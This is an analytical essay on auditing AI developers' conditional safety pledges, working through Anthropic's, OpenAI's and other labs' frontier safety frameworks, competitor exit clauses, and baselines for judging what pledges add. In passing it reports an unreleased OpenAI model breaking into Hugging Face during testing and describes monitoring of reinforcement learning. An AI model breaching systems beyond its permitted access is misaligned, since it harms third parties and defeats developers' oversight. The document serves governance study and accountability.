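# Auditing AI labs' conditional safety commitments against counterfactual baselines

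## What a conditional safety pledge is and what an audit compares

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models have been publishing safety pledges since 2023. Some pledges apply regardless of what other companies do. In a conditional pledge, a company promises to take a precaution if its rivals take it too, or reserves the right to drop one if they don't. An audit of a conditional pledge compares what the company did with what it announced, and with what it would probably have done without the pledge. The auditor has to estimate this last part, the counterfactual, because nobody can observe it.

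### Frontier safety frameworks

Most of these pledges appear in a *frontier safety framework*, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then applies. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their day.) METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. All twelve cover safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

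Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, but they have started to gain legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The exact wording therefore matters, because a company that relaxes a safeguard under an exit clause in its own framework can plausibly claim to be complying.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each company's written commitments against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A high score means that the commitments are good, but they may not require the company to do anything at a given moment, and they may not have changed what it does.

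### Conditions on a model and conditions on rivals

Many promises in these frameworks are conditional in one sense, because they apply once a model becomes dangerous enough. People in the field call them *if-then commitments*. Karnofsky (2024) gave the standard account in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development if they are not ready.

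Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person went to college and has perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

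Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers mostly give models tests that are easier than the task they worry about, and treat a model's failure as a sign that it is still some way from the tripwire. They can also leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when results suggest the tripwire is near.

Part of the appeal is political. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who doubts that they will ever come can both accept the same commitment, because the doubter expects it to cost little beyond the testing. Karnofsky did not think that voluntary commitments would be enough in the long run. He expected companies to race toward large commercial opportunities anyway, and wanted regulation to follow. (He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her, which is worth knowing when one reads his case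 for letting companies go first.)

A basic if-then commitment is triggered by facts about the lab's own model, not by what competitors do. A *conditional pledge* is a measure whose force depends on what competitors do, and an *unconditional pledge* is a measure the lab promises whatever they do. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the labs' commitments, recommends making both kinds of pledge. It says labs should tie many safety measures to warning signs of danger. If a measure would be costly and ineffective for one lab alone, the lab should commit to it on assurance that all other frontier labs will do the same, and should explain how it could get that assurance. This explanation is easy to leave out, but a lab that never specifies what would count as assurance can always say it is not sure yet.

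A lab might want such a condition because holding back a model puts it at a competitive disadvantage, while the danger to everyone depends on what all developers do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet. OpenAI's November 2026 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, contains a rare admission that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", though it gives no figure. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) had found no framework that gave competitive disadvantage as a reason for looking at rivals, although they thought it was a likely one.

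The argument is respectable and describes a real trap, but the companies that make it also benefit from it, and a company that lags on safety can just as easily use it as an excuse.

A pledge can allow for weaker or stronger safeguards depending on what a lab's rivals do. A *weakening condition* lets a lab lower its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. OpenAI added such a condition to its framework in April 2025, and Williams and colleagues reproduce it. If another developer releases a system with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The year before, Karnofsky had suggested a broader "escape clause" that would apply if a developer outside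 the commitments came close to building more capable models.

A *strengthening condition* obliges a lab to do more only if competitors also do more, or only while it leads. Anthropic, for instance, promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay its most capable models until it can. Both promises apply if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk.

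When nobody knows what a lab's competitors are doing, a weakening condition leaves the full safeguard in force, while a strengthening condition leaves the extra safeguard inactive. Such ignorance seems to be common. OpenAI wrote in the same essay that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep comparable standards.

A condition can also apply to a whole document. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September, as Williams and colleagues note, but kept some narrower references to other companies' models.

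The idea behind weakening conditions is *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, such as a competitor's model that is already available. If a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, one more loosely guarded model supposedly adds little risk. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors' models in at least six of the thirteen frameworks they counted, and they are sceptical. Harm from bad medical advice, for example, probably grows with the number of people who use a model that gives it, however bad the advice from other models is. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

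How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. A model might add a great deal of risk compared with the tools of 2023 but almost none compared with last month's releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline limited to older technology, such as that of 2023, from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

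Some statements in a framework do not bind the lab, regardless of what its rivals do. An *aspirational goal* is an aim or recommendation that the lab says it does not commit to meeting. Anthropic describes the goals in its published safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments".

### Four quantities and two gaps

Suppose a company, Lab A, pledges that after training a new model it will wait 60 days before using it to help build the next one, if its main competitors do the same. It will wait at least 14 days regardless. Newspapers report a 60-day wait. The competitors do nothing, so Lab A waits 14 days. Suppose also that its security team would have held the model back for 10 days without the pledge.

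An audit needs four numbers from this story.

| Quantity | Definition | Lab A, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Headline commitment | The commitment as announced or reported, with conditional and aspirational parts counted in full | 60 |
| Unconditional part | What the lab promises whatever its competitors do | 14 |
| Delivered measure | What the lab has observably done | 14 |
| Business-as-usual baseline | An estimate of what the lab would have done without the pledge | 10 |

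The *shortfall* is the headline commitment minus the delivered measure. *Additionality*, a term from climate policy, is the part of the delivered measure that exceeds the business-as-usual baseline.

Shortfall = 60 − 14 = 46 days

Additionality = 14 − 10 = 4 days

Lab A fully kept its pledge. It promised to wait 14 days unconditionally and did so, and its competitors never triggered the conditional part. But it would have waited 10 days without the pledge, so the pledge added only 4 days of delay, compared with the 60 that newspapers reported.

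Whether the 46 missing days are a breach depends on what Lab A's main competitors did. If all of them had adopted a 60-day wait, the pledge would have required Lab A to wait 60 days too, and its 14-day wait would have fallen 46 days short. Lab A's conduct is the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from its record alone whether it broke the pledge.

A lab can also break a pledge that still changes its behavior a lot. Lab B, for example, promises outright to wait 30 days but waits only 20, and without the pledge it would have waited 2. It falls 10 days short of its promise, but the pledge has added 18 days. A scorecard of promises kept would rank Lab B below Lab A, although Lab B's pledge added more than four times as many days.

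A weakening condition can reduce the unconditional part of a pledge even if the lab never uses it. If Lab A's 14-day promise let it match any rival with a shorter wait, the unconditional part would be zero, because a rival might not wait at all. If Lab A still waited 14 days every time, the delivered measure would stay at 14, and the difference between the two would be goodwill.

The shortfall is the more reliable of the two gaps because calculating it requires only the announcement and the record. Additionality also depends on the baseline, and each day of error in the baseline puts it off by a day. If Lab A would have waited 7 days without the pledge, the pledge added 7 days, but if it would have waited 14 anyway, the pledge added nothing. If it would have waited 20, and staff came to treat the promised 14 as all that anyone expected of them, additionality is minus 6 and the pledge did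 harm.

It would often be unfair to blame a lab for a low figure. A cautious lab would have behaved well without its pledges, so its baseline is high and the pledges add little. The figure also covers only the lab's own conduct, so a count of Lab A's days would leave out any effect on regulation or on other labs. Karnofsky values voluntary commitments largely as prototypes for regulation, and AI Lab Watch argues that a lab that announces a good action helps cause other labs to take it.

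The business-as-usual baseline is what the same company would do in the same market without its pledge. It differs from the baseline for marginal risk, which is a world that contains other models or older tools and is used to assess how much danger a model adds.

Most of Lab A's numbers come from a real announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei wants legislation to impose the longer wait, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, so he was making a recommendation, whereas Lab A made a promise conditional on its rivals. The 10-day baseline is invented and is not a claim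 about Anthropic.

### The order of an audit

The numbers depend on one another, so an auditor does best to work in this order:

1. Sort the lab's text into unconditional, conditional and aspirational parts.
2. Test whether the conduct of rivals has met the condition.
3. Where several labs have made their pledges depend on one another, work out what the pledges deliver together, since each lab may be waiting for the rest.
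4. Estimate the business-as-usual baseline, drawing on climate policy, where people have checked conditional pledges and baselines for decades.
5. Compare the delivered measure with the headline commitment and with the baseline.
6. Ask who is in a position to check the results, and what their checks have found.

How much anyone can do of the last of these depends on their access. An outsider can read a framework and note the date of a release, but will struggle to find out when a company's own staff began using a model, or what they would have done otherwise. One proposed remedy is the *embedded evaluator*, an independent assessor who works inside a lab. Amodei's November proposals, as Gupta reported them, would have AI companies grant such evaluators "employee-like access" so that outside experts can verify safety claims.

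## Sorting a lab's text into unconditional, conditional and aspirational parts

An auditor first has to sort the lab's text clause by clause, because a single paragraph of a safety framework can contain a firm commitment, an aspiration and a condition that releases the lab from that commitment.

### Six questions for each clause

For each clause, the auditor answers six questions:

1. Who acts? It may be the lab, or it may be "developers" in general. A lab that recommends something to every developer has not promised to do it.
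2. What does the lab promise? The verb matters most. "Will maintain" is a promise, while "aim to", "expect to", "strive to" and "would strongly consider" are not. "May" and "could" only give permission.
3. By when? The answer can be a date, an event such as a model crossing a danger threshold, or nothing at all.
4. On what condition? Conditions on the lab's own model belong apart from conditions on competitors.
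5. Who decides whether the condition holds, and whether the lab has done enough?
6. What happens by default, if nobody can tell whether the condition holds or if the lab fails to deliver?

A clause is an aspirational goal if the lab is not the one acting or if the verb falls short of a promise. A promise by the lab is a conditional pledge if a competitor's conduct can determine whether it applies. All the lab's other promises are unconditional, including if-then commitments that depend only on its own model.

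Permissions need more care. When a lab says it "may" lower its safeguards, it promises nothing, but it makes any unconditional promise that the permission covers conditional. A permission can apply to the whole policy even if it appears only in a footnote.

Dates also need care. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought rushing made the testing worse. That may well be a good reason, but someone who reads only the policy would not learn about the missed deadline.

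Labs can also rewrite their policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a weaker policy and apply it the same day. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If an auditor counted the power to rewrite a policy as an exit from each clause, every voluntary pledge would be conditional and the sorting would be useless. It is better to note this power once for the whole document and record the version and date of the text.

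Reading a framework literally can lead to harsh conclusions. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied a method they call affordance analysis to OpenAI's framework and stated their conclusion in the title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. A company whose text guarantees nothing may still do a great deal to reduce risk, but an auditor can't attribute those efforts to the text.

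### Anthropic's plans, recommendations and goals

Anthropic's policy is a good place to start because the company has already done some of the sorting. Version 3.4, from July 2026, contains a table with four danger thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

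The plans are a mixture, so coding them all as unconditional and the recommendations as aspirational would be quick but wrong.

The firmest of them concerns known weapons. Anthropic "will maintain or improve" its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls. The details may change, but Anthropic promises that the replacements will be at least as robust. This pledge is unconditional. In the same table cell, Anthropic adds that it expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation but can't guarantee it, and that part is aspirational.

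For novel weapons, Anthropic promises to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses of its models and to share the most worrying threats with policymakers. It does not say that it expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, which it could do while still falling far short of what it recommends.

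The auditor also has to trace each item in the plan for automated research to its source, because the plan's wording can make a goal look like an unconditional pledge. The plan lists five items after the words "We will", including completing "moonshot" research projects on security and logging and analysing all critical AI development inside the company. According to a footnote, the column containing these items only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds none of its own. The moonshots come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals do not bind Anthropic, so the auditor should code them as aspirational.

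Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, read this part a little more generously in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They describe Anthropic as committing to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals. A promise to pursue a goal is firmer than a goal alone, though it is hard to see what would count as breaking that promise.

Anthropic unconditionally promises to maintain a Roadmap, report whether it met the goals, set new goals when it meets them, and keep old versions online. It promises only to "strive" to avoid weakening a goal because it could not reach it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching the moonshot projects and finishing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them, which was sensible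 because launching a project is easier than finishing it.

Most of the remaining unconditional pledges concern reporting and procedure, so apart from the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic has committed itself more firmly to explaining how dangerous its models are than to making them safe. It will publish a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its models every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk of certain kinds than the models it has already publicly analysed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. It will also commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

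The sixth question remains partly open even for the unconditional pledges. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet those pledges.

### Three scenarios about competitors

The conditional pledges are in Appendix A of the policy, where Anthropic describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then promises | Does it promise to delay? |
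|---|---|---|---|
| "Anthropic in the lead" | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| "Competitors have strong safety measures" | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it has caught up |
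| "General upleveling" | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

All three contain strengthening conditions. The two promises to delay also depend on the phrase "highly capable", which means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if either Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

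"Dramatically" means double the rate of progress, compared with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI training grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

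This is a high bar, and Anthropic's promise to delay applies only once the company decides that a model has crossed the bar or is about to.

Anthropic's promise for the lead scenario is easier to end than to trigger. It applies only once Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends when Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. A vague rumour about a rival's training run might be enough to end it.

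The scenarios also leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, and a competitor that can't show it has contained the risks will soon have one too. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. This is the situation that worries Anthropic most, and its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the scenarios don't cover, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. A coder should record the first statement as an intention and the second as a permission, and neither as a pledge.

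### One row in full: security against theft by a state

A state that steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against such theft once the models reach the threshold for automated research, probably with security roughly at Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. The table below applies the six questions to everything in the policy that is relevant to weight theft by states.

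| Question | Unconditional part | Conditional part | Aspirational part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Anthropic | Anthropic | "A frontier developer", meaning all of them |
| What? | Keep ASL-3 security controls, or better | If in the lead, require a strong argument "along the lines of" the industry recommendations. If competitors are safe, match their overall risk reduction | Make a strong argument that theft would not help even teams with the backing of top-tier states to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also plans moonshot research |
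| By when? | Already in force | When Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | At the threshold for automated research |
| On what condition about rivals? | None | No rival is close, or every rival that is close can show that it has contained the risks | None, though the standard depends on which actors have joined a safety regime |
| Who decides? | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, on its "best judgment" | Anthropic for now, though it would prefer third parties to judge such arguments for the whole industry |
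| What happens by default? | ASL-3 security continues | No extra duty | No duty |

The unconditional part offers limited protection against a state. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, arguing that its models did not yet warrant protection against them. That may have been true, but Anthropic could keep its promise to maintain the standard without protecting against these insiders.

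The conditional part is also looser than it looks. If its competitors are safe, Anthropic promises to match their *overall* risk reduction, so it could make up for weaker security with better safeguards elsewhere. Only the lead scenario commits Anthropic to something like the recommendation. Even there, a strong argument would only "likely" involve Level 4, so Anthropic could try to make its case another way.

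The recommendation is also conditional, because developers should calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to guard against theft by each other. This seems reasonable, but the recommended level of security could fall if more countries and companies joined.

Anthropic has unconditionally promised only to keep the security it already has, although a headline could truthfully report that it calls for security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

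### How the default flipped

Anthropic's policy has included some exception for bad behaviour by others since its first version. As Williams and colleagues document, Anthropic reserved the right in September 2023 to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation where a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help with the defence. It would loosen them only in consultation with government authorities.

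In October 2024, version 2.0 greatly broadened the exit clause. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Version 2.0 also dropped the reference to consulting the authorities first. Instead, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

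An auditor would code both clauses as weakening conditions, but the trigger changed from an emergency to something that could happen in ordinary competition. The broader exit clause was in a footnote, and as Williams and Freund note, it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, reversed how its safeguards depend on competitors. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic previously started from a high level of future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

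The change in default matters mainly when a lab can't tell what its rivals are doing. In that case, the lab would keep its strong safeguards on under the old default and leave them off under the new one.

Suppose Anthropic can establish in 30 percent of cases that a competitor is lax, and in 10 percent that all its competitors are careful. In the other 60 percent it can't tell. (These figures are invented.) Under the old default, strong safeguards apply in at least 70 percent of cases, since Anthropic may lower them only in the 30 percent where it can show laxity, and it doesn't have to. Under the new default they apply in 10 percent, leaving aside cases where Anthropic is far ahead. More generally, if *q* is the share of cases where the lab can show that a rival is lax, and *p* the share where it can show that all of them are careful, the difference is:

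(1 − *q*) − *p* = 1 − *p* − *q*

This is the share of cases in which the lab can't tell. Switching to the new default loses more protection when labs know less about one another.

The flip affects only future safeguards. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any that were already in place. For an audit, version 3.0 reduced the headline commitment but did not change the safeguards already delivered.

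### Competitor clauses at other labs

Anthropic has since replaced the clause that Williams and colleagues examined. The table below classifies the clauses of the other five labs on their list, using the wording they quote, which was current in October 2025.

| Lab and date of text | Where the condition is | Limits on using it, in the quoted wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | In a separate clause on marginal risk | OpenAI must confirm the facts, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
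| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | In a note on recommended security levels | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Inside the definition of its "critical" danger threshold | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Among the factors in a "holistic" risk assessment | None |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Inside the definitions of its danger thresholds | None |

All five work, or could work, as weakening conditions, and OpenAI's is the most restrained. Its default is the full safeguard, and any adjustment applies only in the capability area where the competitor has been lax. OpenAI still judges for itself whether it has met the requirements. In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases" a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the clause itself covers a developer that might "develop or release" one. A competitor's unreleased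 model could therefore trigger it, although outsiders would find that much harder to check.

Google DeepMind describes its security levels as recommendations. It may adjust them if, for example, a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also observes that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Someone at the company could easily cite this observation as a reason not to adopt a safeguard before other labs do, although it is neither a commitment nor an exemption from one.

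Meta's condition is the easiest to miss. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that could help a terrorist build a weapon. Taken literally, neither model meets the definition, because the terrorist could use the other one. Meta would not have to lower a safeguard or announce anything, because the threshold that triggers the safeguard would not apply. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition, so the definition may be less permissive than it sounds.

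Amazon's thresholds require "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Existing tools might include other companies' models, but Amazon does not say so. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, and explicitly counts open-weights models among them. A coder should mark Microsoft's clause as conditional on rivals' models and Amazon's as possibly conditional on them.

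OpenAI is now replacing its framework. In July 2026, during testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI found that another model, Astra, might have reached its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thinks it no longer fits. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment, but does not mention the competitor clause. Until OpenAI publishes a new text, an auditor has to keep coding the April 2025 version of the clause.

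Much of what OpenAI says about its safeguards is in blog posts. For example, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which its more capable models use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm. Neither rule depends on competitors, so a coder would call both unconditional. But a rule in a blog post is easier to drop than one in a framework, and it may well fall outside a law that requires companies to follow their frameworks.

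The monitoring also shows why an auditor should code the lab's own text rather than coverage of it. Constantin describes the monitoring as taking "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI's figure is a smaller amount, roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models being monitored, and OpenAI says this varies a lot between workloads.

OpenAI's later posts don't settle what the new framework will contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says the company is working on a framework to codify its practices. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, OpenAI was reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research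 to internal use to release. A coder should classify the safety cases as an aspirational goal and the reviews as a description of current practice, not as a promise about the future.

Sweeping statements can be the easiest to code. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive and its president as saying that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and they call on other developers to make the same commitment. The statement is aspirational, however sincerely they hold it, because it has an actor but no date, no test of when humans have surrendered control, and nobody assigned to decide whether they have.

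### The dispute over the pause commitment

Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause is the most controversial change in any of these texts. Until version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Critics see a broken promise, and much of the press took a similar view. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, and then "rolled that back". Anthropic's defenders can reply that the commitment had always been conditional, because of the exit in the footnote. Williams and Freund accept this but add that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky, who led the work on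 version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic put the commitment in the executive summary and the clause that let it withdraw in a footnote, and it could expect most people to read only the summary. It complied with its written terms, but it left the summary's wording unchanged for more than two years.

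Williams and Freund also consider whether Anthropic should have kept the commitment, and think it had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exit, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company won't keep. Their first reaction was rather negative, but a closer look made them more positive, particularly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports help to compensate for the changes. They also worried less than others about the loss of the commitment, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

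But a promise that a company might break still has some effect. Williams and Freund acknowledge that the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is unacceptable, then explains why it is going ahead, will not have the same effect.

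Anthropic argues that its old policy gave it a reason to deny that any model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. There is some evidence that the policy was under strain. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy, along with its promise to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks.

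The timing of Anthropic's decision to remove the rule is consistent with both a critic's account and Anthropic's own. A critic will say that Anthropic removed the rule just as it was about to constrain the company. Anthropic can answer that it was trying to escape exactly this kind of pressure, and that it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

Even after the rewrite, Anthropic still has a reason not to declare a model "highly capable", because Appendix A may then require it to delay its work. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the definition again, so that the acceleration test is not met if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but other factors are slowing it down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic has an argument for this, since level progress may stay level, but it keeps redefining a threshold that could delay its own work.

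The collective action argument is the hardest to answer. Williams and Freund agree that a careful lab that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. They conclude that if only regulation can solve this problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does, although they recognise that the political climate is difficult. They also argue that the problem doesn't excuse the lack of commitments that would give competitors little advantage. Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

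In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its own work without any promise from its competitors. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a leading lab had done so over cyber risks. So a lab can stop alone for a while, but Anthropic worries about much longer pauses. Karnofsky has stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, and claims that the highest level of security on RAND's scale is not currently possible. Anews reports that OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of a later pause as a reason for common standards.

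The remaining worry is that Anthropic has given other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Many of them modelled their frameworks on its policy. Williams and Freund fear that some will copy Anthropic's weaker commitments but not the Risk Reports and Roadmap it added to compensate.

Judging by the dates, the trouble began earlier. Anthropic widened its exit in October 2024, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI published their own competitor clauses between February and April 2025. They may not have been copying Anthropic, since they had the same commercial reasons to want an exit. Since version 3.0 appeared, OpenAI has tightened its practices after a serious incident of its own. Its new framework will be a better test. The critics would have a strong case if OpenAI kept the right to match a laxer competitor but dropped its promise to announce the change and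 stay more protective.

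## Testing whether a rival's conduct has met the condition

A lab that wants to use a weakening condition has to establish facts about another company's model. Williams and colleagues divide this task into three steps, which an auditor can treat as questions:

1. Has the rival's model crossed the capability threshold?
2. Are the rival's safeguards really weaker?
3. If the lab lowered its own safeguards, would total risk stay about the same?

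Relaxing the commitment is justified only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The companies' frameworks don't describe how the companies would answer them, so an auditor has to ask what evidence the lab had and in which direction it would probably err.

A lab can be fairly confident about each question and still have a weak case. If it is 80 percent sure of each answer, and the answers are independent, it can be only 51 percent sure that all three are correct (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). To be 90 percent sure overall, it would have to be about 97 percent sure of each.

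### Has the rival's model crossed the threshold?

The best evidence is the rival's own admission. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra met the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had some reason not to exaggerate, because the announcement committed it to stronger safeguards, but a frightening rating can also serve as advertising.

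Even when a rival's admission is sincere, it relies on the rival's own definition. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its promises to delay depend on whether Astra can automate AI research, and Anthropic could learn little about that from OpenAI's rating.

Without an admission, the evidence is much weaker. Labs struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a lab may have only system cards (developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety tests), research papers and press releases. Williams and colleagues point out that these sources can be incomplete, rely on tests that aren't comparable, or exaggerate what the model can do. They worry about false positives, where a lab overestimates a rival's model and uses the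 mistake to justify relaxing its own commitments.

A lab that tests the rival's model itself will probably err the other way and understate the danger, because it usually gets only the public version, which may refuse many of the relevant questions. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests its own models using a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, gives it the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

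The second kind of error, underestimating rivals, is safer. A lab that makes it will leave its weakening condition unused. The lab may also believe that it has a clear lead, which brings stricter duties under Anthropic's policy. Overestimating rivals gives the lab more freedom in both respects, so an auditor should be most suspicious of a lab that describes its competitors' models as very powerful.

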